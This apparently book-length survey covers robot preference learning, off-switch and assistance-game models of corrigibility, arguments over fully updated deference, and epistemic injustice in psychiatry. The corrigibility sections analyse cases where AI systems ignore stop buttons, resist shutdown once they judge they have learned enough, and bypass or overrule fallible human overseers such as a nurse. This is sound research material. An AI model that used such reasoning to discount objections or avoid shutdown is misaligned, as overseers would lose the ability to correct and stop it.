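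In tests on a real arm and a user study in simulation, this approach learned preferences that applied more widely than those learned from full demonstrations, with much less human input. It still required ten traces for each missing feature in a comparison in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022). The person must also be able to show what matters by moving the arm. If an unrelated feature happens to explain the original push, the robot never asks for traces.

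*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) addresses some of these problems by letting people move the objects instead of the robot's arm. Dragging an arm away from a laptop also changes its posture, the length of its path and its distance from the table's edge. If the person moves the laptop and the robot repeats the same motion, only the laptop can explain the correction. In one simulated test, a cup that didn't matter stood next to a laptop that did. Models trained on movements of the arm learned to avoid the area where both objects had stood. One model trained on movements of the laptop learned something close to the right rule, but three others didn't. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so it isn't yet known how well other people can use the method.

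Sometimes the feature is on the list but people pay little attention to it when they demonstrate a task. If their paths pass a laptop at widely varying distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the mug. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this variation to choose a question. For example, the robot says it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind.

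In a test with 12 people and a real robot arm, new demonstrations improved the robot's score by 0.021 on average after it named the neglected feature, on a scale normalised to the range of possible rewards. Demonstrations given without that information made the robot slightly worse. Its score fell by 0.018 when it asked for them without explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned so far. The robot always named the right feature in this study, and the method can only ask about features already on its list.

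People can also start the exchange. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. A user can ask why it won't pick up a greenish cup, and it may answer that it hasn't detected a green mug. If it refuses an action because it has recorded the microwave as closed, the user can reply that the microwave is open, and this directly overrides the system's record.

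In tests on 40 recorded situations, the system correctly explained every failure to locate an object and about 79 percent of failures caused by an unmet condition. Some errors came from names in its database, which listed a kitchen cabinet by its product name, "ikea_bagganas". The language model sometimes took this to mean an IKEA bag. Adding a dictionary of unusual names raised the success rate for unmet conditions from about 79 to 92 percent. The researchers haven't yet tested the system with users. They also limit these corrections to objects and actions already in the robot's database, because teaching it a new one often requires an expert.

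## When an assistant stops deferring to a fallible human

When the user tells the wheelchair-mounted arm that the microwave is open, her correction comes in time only because the arm stopped and gave its reason before acting. The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, models this choice between acting and waiting for a person's verdict. It is an assistance game, a formal model in which a machine tries to serve a human's goals without knowing exactly what they are.

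### Moves and payoffs

A robot is considering an action that would be worth U to a human. The human knows U but can't write it down for the robot, which has only a range of guesses about it. The robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or presses the off switch. Both players receive the same payoff:

| Robot's move | Human would press the switch | Human would let it go ahead |
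|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Announces the action and waits | 0 | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its better alternative:

incentive to wait = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action worth U go ahead, and E means the average over the robot's guesses.

A rational human lets the action go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting for such a person's decision is never worse than the alternatives. Even if the robot is 99 percent sure that the action is good, waiting loses nothing if it is right and prevents harm if it is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

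The result depends on the human's choice carrying information about U. If the switch were triggered by something unrelated to U, such as lightning, the robot would gain nothing by leaving it exposed. The robot must also be uncertain about U, since a robot that is certain an action is good can only treat an objection as a mistake. When the robot is certain of U, waiting is no better than acting on what it already knows if the human is perfectly rational, and worse if the human is not.

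### The value of a fallible human's veto

For a human who sometimes errs, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's guesses about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Their second theorem is

incentive to wait = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

The variance σ² measures how unsure the robot is. The slope π′(U) measures how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow the action as the action gets better, and its average is the human's sensitivity to U. Someone who presses the switch at random has a sensitivity of zero. The size of the mean, |μ|, measures how strongly the robot favours its best guess, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrides that guess. The first term is what the robot expects to gain because overrides depend on U, and the second is what it would expect to lose from overrides if they had nothing to do with U.

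In the invented example below, the robot expects the action to be worth 5. The human judges the action's value with random error and presses the switch if the judgement is negative. The first two columns give the standard deviations of the robot's belief and the human's error.

| Robot's uncertainty | Human's error | First term | Second term | Incentive to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3.52 | 1.54 | +1.98 |
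| 10 | 10 | 2.65 | 1.81 | +0.84 |
| 10 | 30 | 1.25 | 2.19 | −0.94 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.14 | 1.56 | −1.42 |

In the third row, the robot stops waiting because the human is a poor judge. In the fourth, it stops waiting because it has become more confident in its own judgment, even though the human is as good a judge as in the second row.

An assistant should sometimes stop deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car's task is clear, so σ² is small. Something may be wrong with the car's driving, but a toddler could hardly understand the problem or respond sensibly. They add that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the toddler's limitation is in reasoning. An impairment is a reason not to defer to someone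 only if it affects the judgement the machine would be deferring to.

A designer could make a robot defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this made the robot less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from. A hospital system built this way would keep calling the nurse about changes it had good reason to make. The researchers conclude that designers need to represent uncertainty accurately, since overconfidence makes a machine hard to correct and underconfidence makes it ineffective.

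### How much human error the machine can tolerate

Suppose the hospital system is considering a risky dose change. It has a 90 percent chance of being worth +10 to the patient and a 10 percent chance of being worth −20. Making the change at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7. Waiting for a nurse who never errs is worth 9, because she stops every harmful change. If she makes the wrong decision at a rate e, for good and bad changes alike, waiting is worth

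9 × (1 − e) − 2 × e = 9 − 11e.

This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 18 percent.

If the chance of harm falls to 2 percent, acting at once is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2e, so waiting is now better only if the nurse's error rate, e, is below about 4 percent. It is no longer worth waiting for a nurse who errs one time in ten.

Following this rule helps the patient when the system has correctly estimated both the nurse's error rate and its own chance of doing harm. But an error in either estimate can make it bypass a competent nurse, such as one who errs 5 percent of the time when the system's real chance of doing harm is 10 percent.

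| The system's estimates | Nurse's error rate | Chance of harm | Acting at once | Waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5% | 10% | 7.00 | 8.45 | Wait |
| Too low an opinion of the nurse | 25% | 10% | 7.00 | 6.25 | Act |
| Too high an opinion of itself | 5% | 2% | 9.40 | 9.29 | Act |

Either mistake leaves the patient worse off by 1.45 on average. When the system doesn't wait for the nurse, 10 percent of such changes do harm, compared with 0.5 percent when it does. The mistake may also last, because a system that doesn't wait gets no record of which changes the nurse would have stopped, and so no new evidence about how often she is wrong.

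The threshold for waiting is also the threshold for overruling her. If e is exactly 2/11, an objection leaves a two-thirds chance that the change is good, so the expected gain equals the expected harm. If e is any higher, the change still looks worthwhile after she objects. A system that discounts her objections enough to overrule them therefore has no reason, within this model, to wait for them.

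A single error rate hides the difference between false alarms and missed problems. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the bell curve and allow any pattern of belief and error. The robot's choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. Waiting is worth

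P(good) × P(human right if good) × average gain + P(bad) × P(human wrong if bad) × average loss,

where the loss is a negative number. (The paper's main theorem misprints the last probability, but its proof has the correct one.)

With the original odds, the value of waiting is 9 × (1 − false alarm rate) − 2 × miss rate. If a nurse catches every bad change but also stops a quarter of the good ones, that value is 6.75, and the system would bypass her. For the tired nurse from the earlier calculation, who objects to 40 percent of bad doses and 1 percent of good ones, it is 7.71, so she is still worth waiting for even though she misses most of the bad doses.

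### Learning from orders

The robot's uncertainty is given in the off-switch game, whereas *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that has to learn what a human wants from her orders. At each step she orders an action, and the robot takes whichever action looks best given all her orders so far. The paper measures the robot's obedience, or how often it does what she ordered, and its advantage over a robot that always obeys.

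If the robot's model of the human is correct, the best learning robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and it does better whenever the human is not perfectly rational. In the simulations, the robot had ten possible actions, each with ten features, and the human was noisily rational, so she erred more often when less was at stake. The robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed her orders only when they were the best available. When the human was more irrational, the robot learned more slowly but eventually gained a larger advantage over the obedient robot.

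Milli and colleagues then gave the robot wrong models of the human and found that the effect of misjudging her rationality depended on how the robot learned. One robot uses the preferences that make her past orders most probable. A wrong rationality level only multiplies all its estimated preferences by the same factor, so its actions don't change. The other robot also uses its prior beliefs about what people want, which is the best method when the model is right. But a false diagnosis of irrationality can mislead this robot, because if it thinks she is more random than she is, it gives her orders too little weight against those beliefs.

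Leaving out features that the human cared about made the robot less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes worse for her than a blindly obedient one. The robot follows an order only if some set of preferences it can represent would make that order the best choice, so with too few features it rejects more of her sensible orders. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still eventually reached the largest possible advantage over blind obedience.

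This suggested a way to detect missing features. The first robot, which goes only by past orders, should nearly always obey the first order it receives. Milli and colleagues had it obey ten orders while checking whether it would have chosen the same action had each been the only order it had heard. If it often would not have, it kept obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the unchecked one when features were missing, and equally well when none were. Like situational confidence, the check treats puzzling orders as evidence that the robot's model is wrong rather than that the human is. Milli and colleagues want robots eventually to decide for themselves when to obey, but to err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

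### A stop button for a broken machine

All these results for the learning robot assume that the rest of the machine works. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when it doesn't. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an earlier name for this kind of assistance game.

In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the human wants. The human can tell the robot which option to take. But there is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so that the robot scores the −50 outcome as +54. A robot with this fault takes the risky option whatever the human says, because it scores that option as either 2 or 54, both higher than 1. In 5 percent of all cases the human loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5.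 Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human would be better off without the robot.

A stop button doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. Shutdown is worth 0, and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on, so it ignores the button. It can do this even if it understands the human's wishes perfectly, because its error is in how it scores them. Carey then hard-codes the robot to stop when told. The human can now order the safe option and press the button if the robot takes the risky one. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9.

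Even this protection fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the button works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down has the same problem that Soares and colleagues found with their shutdown button. Too large a reward makes the robot shut down every time. If the reward exactly equals what the robot would have expected from carrying on, even the smallest benefit from avoiding the button is enough to make the robot avoid it.

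Carey argues that people need a stop button most when every other safeguard has failed and the machine is already ignoring its operators. A button that works only if the machine has the right goals, prior beliefs and list of actions is of little use then. The ten-order check has the same weakness. Suppose a robot's software can't tell a better action from a worse one, and always performs the worse one. The human keeps ordering the better action, the robot records each order as exactly what it predicted, and it passes the test. If the better action is to shut down, the robot will never shut down again after the test ends.

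A single misplaced sign is an extreme case, but Carey says that wrong prior beliefs can cause the same problem. These errors don't refute the theorems, which assume a correct model. Carey proposes a small, separately verified module that can shut the machine down even when the rest of the software is badly wrong, and goals that give the machine no reason to remove the module. Other designs make deference a rule. For example, Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks deference strictly above any task reward.

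### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raises a different objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. He argues that a machine that defers because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-invented the off-switch game and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

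In the article's example, an AI considers three equally likely theories: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, which rules out blue. If the AI now guesses between the other two, it will be right half the time. If it lets itself be shut down, people will pursue what they really want. Shutting down is the better choice as long as they achieve at least half of what the AI could have achieved if it had known the answer. So far, this is the same reasoning as in the off-switch game.

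But the AI can also refuse to shut down, find out which of the two theories is true, perhaps just by asking, and then act on it. By its own standards, this is better than shutting down. If none of its theories describes what people want, no answer will teach it what they want, and it will resist shutdown exactly when they need to stop it. Yudkowsky adds that an AI can foresee reaching this point, which gives it a reason to protect itself before it has finished learning.

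Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted the gap this argument relies on. In their game, the robot's only source of information is the human's decision about the switch. They wrote that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide whether to act.

Russell replies that the paperclip example assumes its conclusion. The AI in it is certain that people want one of three absurd things, which is possible only if its designers gave every other possibility a probability of zero. With a broad enough set of possibilities, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Refusing to shut down in order to keep observing could also do harm, for instance if the AI is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. By the logic of the off-switch game, the AI should therefore announce that it wants to go on observing and let people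 decide, unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless. Russell also argues that small errors are tolerable. If the AI's final goal gives people 99.9 percent of what they could have had, that is "probably way better than their own unaided efforts".

Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He believes every learning rule anyone can currently state would end up far from what people value. Nobody would need to switch off an AI with a perfect rule, but that AI still wouldn't let anyone correct the rule if it turned out to be wrong.

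According to Astral Codex Ten, the main question is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nothing can correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem makes this more plausible, because an AI may assign some probability to the truth and still never find evidence that distinguishes what people want from the mistakes they make. The theorem doesn't prove that the AI's final model would be as disastrous as Yudkowsky expects. But an AI that has finished learning also has a fixed model of human error, so it will attribute any objection it didn't predict to a mistake by the person objecting.

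### When neither side sees everything

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows at least as much as the robot. Garber, Subramani and colleagues dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) but kept the human perfectly rational. They found that the best strategy can still require the robot to act without asking.

In their example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

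| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from its request. She refuses on version 1.0, because the average result would be −1, and agrees on version 2.0, because the average is +2. The overall value is 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from the question that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the overall value rises to 1.75. She makes no mistakes in either case, and the assistant bypasses her because she can't see whether the code is legacy or modern.

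The machine can always defer to a human who has all the relevant information it has, and it never needs to defer if it has all of hers. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the machine defer less. In another version of the example, there are three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the user can see only the first digit, the assistant should always ask. When she can see the full number, it should run one of the two types of code without asking, and the overall value rises from 1 to 4/3.

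If the assistant can tell the user everything it has seen, always deferring is an optimal strategy. But if it can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more to the set can change the best strategy from always deferring to almost never deferring. This is a reason for the hospital system to show the nurse the full order and blood results with the proposed dose, since a warning light alone might not be enough.

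Garber and colleagues don't know how often such cases arise in practice. They also caution that the model's payoffs may leave out some of what people care about, so a strategy that maximises them by avoiding shutdown may not be desirable. They assume that asking the human doesn't reduce the payoff, and they credit *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) with showing that the main results of the original game need this assumption too. In the dosing example, waiting for the nurse who errs 5 percent of the time gains 1.45. If the delay harms the patient by more than that, the system should act without her, even though she is usually right.

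### Learning when to ask

Recent work has moved from single decisions to repeated ones. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an AI agent that chooses at every step whether to act or ask, and a human who chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The human can intervene only if the agent asks. Overman and Bayati proved that, under certain conditions, the agent can't gain by acting more independently in a way that harms the human. One condition is that asking is a burden. Another is that whenever either player gains by changing strategy, a single measure shared by both rises by the same amount. The designer has to set the burdens and penalties so that these conditions hold.

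In one simulation, the agent had learned a route across a grid before the researchers added lava to it. The simulated overseer didn't know where the agent was going and could only replace a dangerous move with a random one that avoided the lava. The two still learned to cooperate. The agent asked near the lava and acted alone elsewhere, and it reached its goal without any safety violations. An overseer who is much worse than the agent at the overall task can therefore still be worth asking, provided she can recognise the danger. The method also reduced safety violations when an agent used software tools to follow vague instructions, although a language model played the human in those tests.

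*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient learning methods with proven guarantees for repeated assistance games. The human's wishes can change every round, and the assistant sees only what she does and how well the round turned out. Over many rounds, the pair are guaranteed to approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a conjecture that most computer scientists reject is true. The human in this model isn't biased or tired, and she follows a learning procedure designed to work with the assistant's. Some failures of cooperation therefore come from the difficulty of the problem, and an assistant that blamed them all on the human would underestimate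 her.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, return to the single decision but have the robot learn from a record of the human's choices. They criticise Wängberg and colleagues for modelling an irrational human as working against their own interests, and instead assume a person who has trouble telling similar options apart. They prove that a robot will always remain under the supervision of a rational human. If the human has limited rationality, the robot will remain under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants. A model that produces a single best estimate of her preferences, as standard neural networks do, doesn't meet that condition.

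Benavoli and colleagues also point out that the way ratings are collected can make people look less rational than they are. Sometimes a rater can't rank two answers, for instance because one is kinder and the other more accurate. If she has to choose anyway, she may pick the first on Monday and the second on Thursday. A robot that assumes she always has a preference will treat the reversal as an error, raise its estimate of her error rate, and become less willing to wait for her decision. They propose letting raters say they can't choose, and training the model on that answer too.

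## Patients whose complaints are read as signs of illness

A robot that overestimates how often a person is wrong stops waiting for her decision. Doctors can make a similar mistake when a patient says that something hurts or that a treatment is wrong, and they take the remark as part of the illness. Philosophers and psychiatrists disagree about when this wrongs the patient and when it is sound clinical judgement.

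Most of the debate uses two concepts from Miranda Fricker's 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. Testimonial injustice is a loss of credibility caused by prejudice against the speaker's group. In one of Fricker's examples, a white police officer asks a black driver whether the car is his and doesn't believe the truthful answer. The officer may not be aware of the prejudice. Fricker distinguishes testimonial injustice from epistemic bad luck, in which the hearer is misled by a usually reliable sign. If a shy man avoids eye contact and pauses mid-sentence, a listener may wrongly conclude that he is lying without treating him unjustly.

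Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people can't make an experience understood because the shared concepts for it are missing. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women who complained of it struggled to be taken seriously. Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, gives the example of postpartum depression. Before doctors recognised it as a medical condition, women who had it often felt ashamed of failing as mothers. This kind of injustice is hard to correct because no individual commits it.

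Fricker also borrowed the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between informants, who tell us things, and sources of information, from which we infer things. Someone who tells you which way is north is an informant, while a man who comes indoors with a wet umbrella is a source of information about the weather, even if he says nothing. Sakakibara (2023) applies this distinction to medicine in *Epistemic injustice in the therapeutic relationship in psychiatry*. Patients are informants when they answer a doctor's questions and sources of information when they give blood. A doctor who treats a complaint as a symptom is using the patient's words only as a source of information.

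### From medicine to psychiatry

Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd applied Fricker's ideas to medicine in 2014. They argued that doctors often presume that ill people are confused, overemotional or too absorbed in their illness to describe it accurately. In one of their cases, a woman told the doctor stitching her wounds after childbirth that it really hurt, and nobody answered. When she asked about anaesthetic, the doctor said there was no need because he had nearly finished. Carel and Kidd suggested that he either hadn't fully registered her pain or hadn't thought it worth a response.

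In *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*, Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025) offer another explanation. If the doctor had only one stitch left to do, an anaesthetic would have meant at least two more needle pricks. He may have heard the patient and chosen the less painful option, and his only failure may have been not explaining it, though nobody seems to have asked either of them.

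A clearer example is curare, a muscle relaxant that surgeons once used as if it were an anaesthetic. The drug paralysed patients, so they couldn't object during the operation. They reported afterwards that they had been in severe pain, but doctors long ignored them.

Crichton and colleagues argue that psychiatric patients are even more exposed to testimonial injustice, partly because the stereotypes about them are so strong. As a medical student in Munich, Paul Crichton met a young psychiatric patient who claimed to be related to the Soviet leader at the time. The consultant took this for a delusion of grandeur, and therefore for evidence of a psychotic illness. The patient's claim later turned out to be true.

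The consultant's initial doubt was reasonable. Suppose that for every psychiatric patient who truthfully claims to be related to a head of state, a thousand make the claim because of a delusion. The odds are then 1,000 to 1 against the young man before anyone has checked his story. But the consultant also concluded from the same remark that the man was psychotic. That conclusion depends on the claim being false, so it can't count as further evidence against the claim. A doctor who reasons in this circle will become more certain than the evidence justifies, and may see no point in asking the man's family.

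In another of their cases, a young man had stood near the edge of a high cliff for about an hour before passers-by called the police. He agreed to enter hospital and stay voluntarily, but the staff didn't trust him to stay, so they detained him. At a tribunal, his community nurse explained that he had had suicidal thoughts for many years, had often gone to the same cliff, and had entered hospital voluntarily several times. All of this was in the hospital's notes. The nurse accepted that there would always be some risk but thought his friends and family could help manage it, and the tribunal ended the detention.

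Crichton and colleagues also write that patients who know the psychiatric system become reluctant to mention psychotic symptoms, because doing so can lead to detention and forced medication. If they mention them anyway, a psychiatrist may conclude that the symptoms are worse than they sound, reasoning that a healthier person would have kept quiet.

Richard Lakeman, a mental health professional, could compare how the same colleagues treated him before and during a period of mental distress. Stammers and Pulvermacher (2020) summarise his account in *The value of doing philosophy in mental health contexts*. When he told his colleagues about reactions he was having to a prescribed psychiatric drug, they took his word less seriously than they had before, though his professional knowledge hadn't changed. Distress may have made him a worse judge of some things, but only he could feel what the drug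 was doing to him. A bad reaction to a drug can also cause distress, so a colleague who discounts a report because the speaker is distressed may be ignoring the cause of that distress.

### Prejudice, reasonable doubt and overshadowing

A doctor may disbelieve a patient because of prejudice about a diagnosis, because of good evidence against what the patient has just said, or because a psychiatric diagnosis seems to explain a physical complaint. People often fail to distinguish these reasons, although they need different remedies.

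Prejudice about a diagnosis affects how people hear everything the patient says, but mental illness rarely impairs judgement on every subject. The philosopher Abigail Gosselin points out that a person with anorexia may be completely irrational about food and weight and rational about everything else. The diagnosis alone is therefore little help to a doctor deciding whether to believe such a patient when she says her chest hurts.

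When doctors reasonably doubt a patient, they doubt a particular statement. In *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist*, Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023) imagine a depressed patient in an emergency room who denies any recent suicide attempt. His blood contains a nearly toxic level of a common painkiller, and he has abrasions around his neck. These findings would give the doctors reason to doubt the same denial from anyone, whatever their diagnosis. The doctors would also look for other explanations of the abrasions.

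The absence of a finding is much weaker evidence than a finding. Before doctors had endoscopes to look inside the stomach, they diagnosed gastric ulcers from the pain patients described. Once they had endoscopes, they began to treat the same pain as less significant if the stomach looked normal. Sakakibara calls this highly problematic, because a test can miss an illness or measure the wrong thing. The same problem arises when a hospital AI system rejects a nurse's warning because nothing in the chart supports it.

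Sakakibara, a psychiatrist, accepts that psychiatrists sometimes have to treat what a patient says as a symptom. One example, based on several real cases, is a student called John, who said that a shadowy organisation was taking over the government and that spies were discussing him. His grades had fallen, and he had stopped washing and withdrawn to his room. After a few weeks of medication he could go out alone, and said there were fewer spies. His psychiatrist didn't believe him, but she used what he said about the spies to measure whether the drug was working.

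According to Sakakibara, a psychiatrist is justified in treating a patient's words as symptoms only under three conditions. The psychiatrist must have objective grounds beyond the diagnosis itself, act for the patient's benefit, and do so as little as possible, so that she goes on believing the patient about other things. The first condition is close to Christensen's Independence principle, since it rules out dismissing a claim merely because of who made it.

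Doctors can meet these conditions and still be wrong. Police brought Mr M.G., a young man with a schizoaffective disorder, to a psychiatric hospital after he threatened to attack someone who he said had abused one of his close relatives. He was irritable, his speech was pressured, and he believed that the television was referring to him. The accusation was true, but the psychiatrist judged it to be delusional and had him admitted against his will. Sakakibara considers it too harsh to call this an injustice, because there was specific evidence of psychosis and the threat of violence left no time to investigate. But the evidence of psychosis didn't show whether the relative had been abused, so the hospital still had reason to look into the accusation once the immediate danger had passed.

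Diagnostic overshadowing occurs when doctors attribute a physical complaint to a mental illness the patient is known to have. Elyn Saks had a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, when she went to an emergency room with an unusual and severe headache. The doctor learned she had a history of schizophrenia, assumed the headache was part of a psychotic episode, and sent her home without a proper examination.

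This is explaining away, as in the example of the house that jumps. The patient's illness makes other causes of the headache less likely only to the extent that it causes headaches like this one. Sakakibara argues that doctors need stronger evidence to dismiss a complaint when a mistake would do more harm, and missing a brain haemorrhage is one of the most harmful mistakes they can make.

Sakakibara adds that the doctor didn't act on his own theory. If schizophrenia had brought Saks to the emergency room, her condition was getting worse and she needed psychiatric care, but he offered none. An AI system can fail in the same way if it uses a nurse's exhaustion as an excuse to ignore her stop command but does nothing about the risk of an exhausted nurse looking after the patient.

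Saks's case can't show how common overshadowing is. Some of the best-known figures come from heart attack care. In *Mental Disorders and Use of Cardiovascular Procedures After Myocardial Infarction* (2000), Benjamin Druss and colleagues examined the records of more than 100,000 Americans aged 65 or over. After adjustment for other differences, patients with schizophrenia were less than half as likely as patients without a mental disorder to have cardiac catheterisation, a test for blocked heart arteries. Among patients who had the test, those with and without mental disorders had similar rates of the operations that often follow it, so the gap arose mainly before the test. Overshadowing could explain this, but patients may also have refused the test, or doctors may have thought them too frail for it. The records don't show what the patients said or how the doctors interpreted it.

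### Rosenhan's pseudopatients

*On Being Sane in Insane Places* (1973) is the most famous evidence that psychiatrists misread ordinary behaviour, but it is also among the least reliable. In it, the psychologist David Rosenhan reported that he and seven other healthy people had gone to 12 American hospitals and complained of hearing voices that said "empty", "hollow" and "thud". They said they had told the truth about their lives, apart from changing details such as names and jobs. Every hospital admitted them, nearly always with a diagnosis of schizophrenia. Once admitted, they behaved normally and said the voices had stopped. They stayed an average of 19 days, and the hospitals typically discharged them with a diagnosis of schizophrenia "in remission".

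Rosenhan said that staff interpreted normal behaviour in light of the diagnosis. Pseudopatients took notes openly, and a nurse recorded one of them as engaging in "writing behavior". Other patients were more suspicious than the staff, and during three of the stays 35 of 118 voiced doubts. Some guessed that the pseudopatient was a journalist or a professor.

Psychiatrists objected at the time that the pseudopatients had lied about a serious symptom. Seymour Kety compared them to someone who secretly drinks a quart of blood and then vomits it in an emergency room. Doctors who diagnosed an ulcer would have been deceived, but their mistake would be little evidence of how well they recognise ulcers.

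The journalist Susannah Cahalan, whose brain inflammation doctors had once mistaken for a psychiatric illness, at first admired Rosenhan's study but later found more serious problems with it. The hospital records she obtained for *The Great Pretender* (2019) showed that he had reported much more than hearing three words. He had told the admitting doctor that he had put copper pots over his ears to block out the noises and that he had thought about suicide. This gave the doctor much better grounds to admit him than the published paper suggested.

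Cahalan could identify only one of the other seven pseudopatients. She also located a ninth, Harry Lando, who had found his stay helpful and whose data Rosenhan had left out. She came to suspect that Rosenhan had invented at least some of the remaining six. She couldn't prove it, but the study's numbers are no longer usable as evidence of how often psychiatrists make this mistake.

### When dissent is the symptom

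In some historical cases, the diagnosis rested entirely on the objection. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright described "drapetomania", a supposed disease that caused enslaved people to run away. He recommended whipping to prevent it. The only sign of the disease was that a person tried to escape slavery, which needs no medical explanation.

Soviet psychiatrists used a diagnosis of "sluggish schizophrenia", developed by Andrei Snezhnevsky and his school in Moscow. The diagnosis didn't require hallucinations or obvious delusions, and a patient could seem well for years. Psychiatrists could count persistent complaints about the authorities or plans to reform society as symptoms. The poet Natalya Gorbanevskaya received the diagnosis after she took part in a 1968 protest on Red Square against the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and the authorities confined her to a psychiatric hospital.

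A brain scan could have shown that Saks's doctor was wrong, but no test could have cleared Gorbanevskaya, because the disputed behaviour was itself the criterion for the illness. Every further protest counted as evidence for the diagnosis, as with the self-sealing interpretations discussed earlier. These regimes also had an interest in silencing the people they diagnosed, whereas most doctors who misjudge a complaint are trying to help.

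### The case against the charge of injustice

Kious and colleagues doubt that the concept of epistemic injustice helps psychiatrists. They accept that such injustice sometimes occurs, but object that the concept's proponents generalise from a few cases. They also think people can criticise those cases as bad medicine without a new concept. Crichton and colleagues, for example, describe a former nun whom a hospital detained for burning incense at home to drive away evil spirits. A tribunal found that her beliefs fitted her religion and that there was no evidence of psychosis. Kious and colleagues reply that any skilled psychiatrist should know the difference between religious belief and psychosis. On this view, the team treating the man at the cliff should likewise have read its own notes.

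Their strongest argument is that a psychiatric diagnosis differs from race or sex, because psychosis, dementia and delirium often affect what people can report accurately. They add that psychiatrists reach their judgements over time. If a new patient says he is the son of Elon Musk, psychiatrists will doubt him at first, then interview him again, call his relatives and check his records. If he is telling the truth, the psychiatrists will probably find out. They fear that psychiatrists who worry about appearing unjust will act as though they believe everything, which could also harm patients like the man with the marks on his neck, who needs a doctor to doubt him.

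Nielsen and colleagues add that nobody has measured how often epistemic injustice occurs in healthcare. They list nine general claims that recur in the literature and say that none has empirical support. These include the claims that epistemic injustice is common and that clinicians often dismiss patients because of stereotypes. Carel, Kidd and Crichton originally acknowledged the lack of evidence, but later writers cited them as though they had provided it.

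There is also no settled way to recognise a case of testimonial injustice. Some published cases rely only on an observer's judgement and others only on the patient's complaint, and it is unclear what to conclude if the two disagree. Fricker's definition requires prejudice in the hearer, so a patient's feeling of being ignored can't establish testimonial injustice by itself. The consultant in Munich may have made an innocent mistake about an improbable story. Doctors also deliberately ignore some remarks they judge medically irrelevant, as one doctor did when patients told him that their elbow hurt when they ate lettuce.

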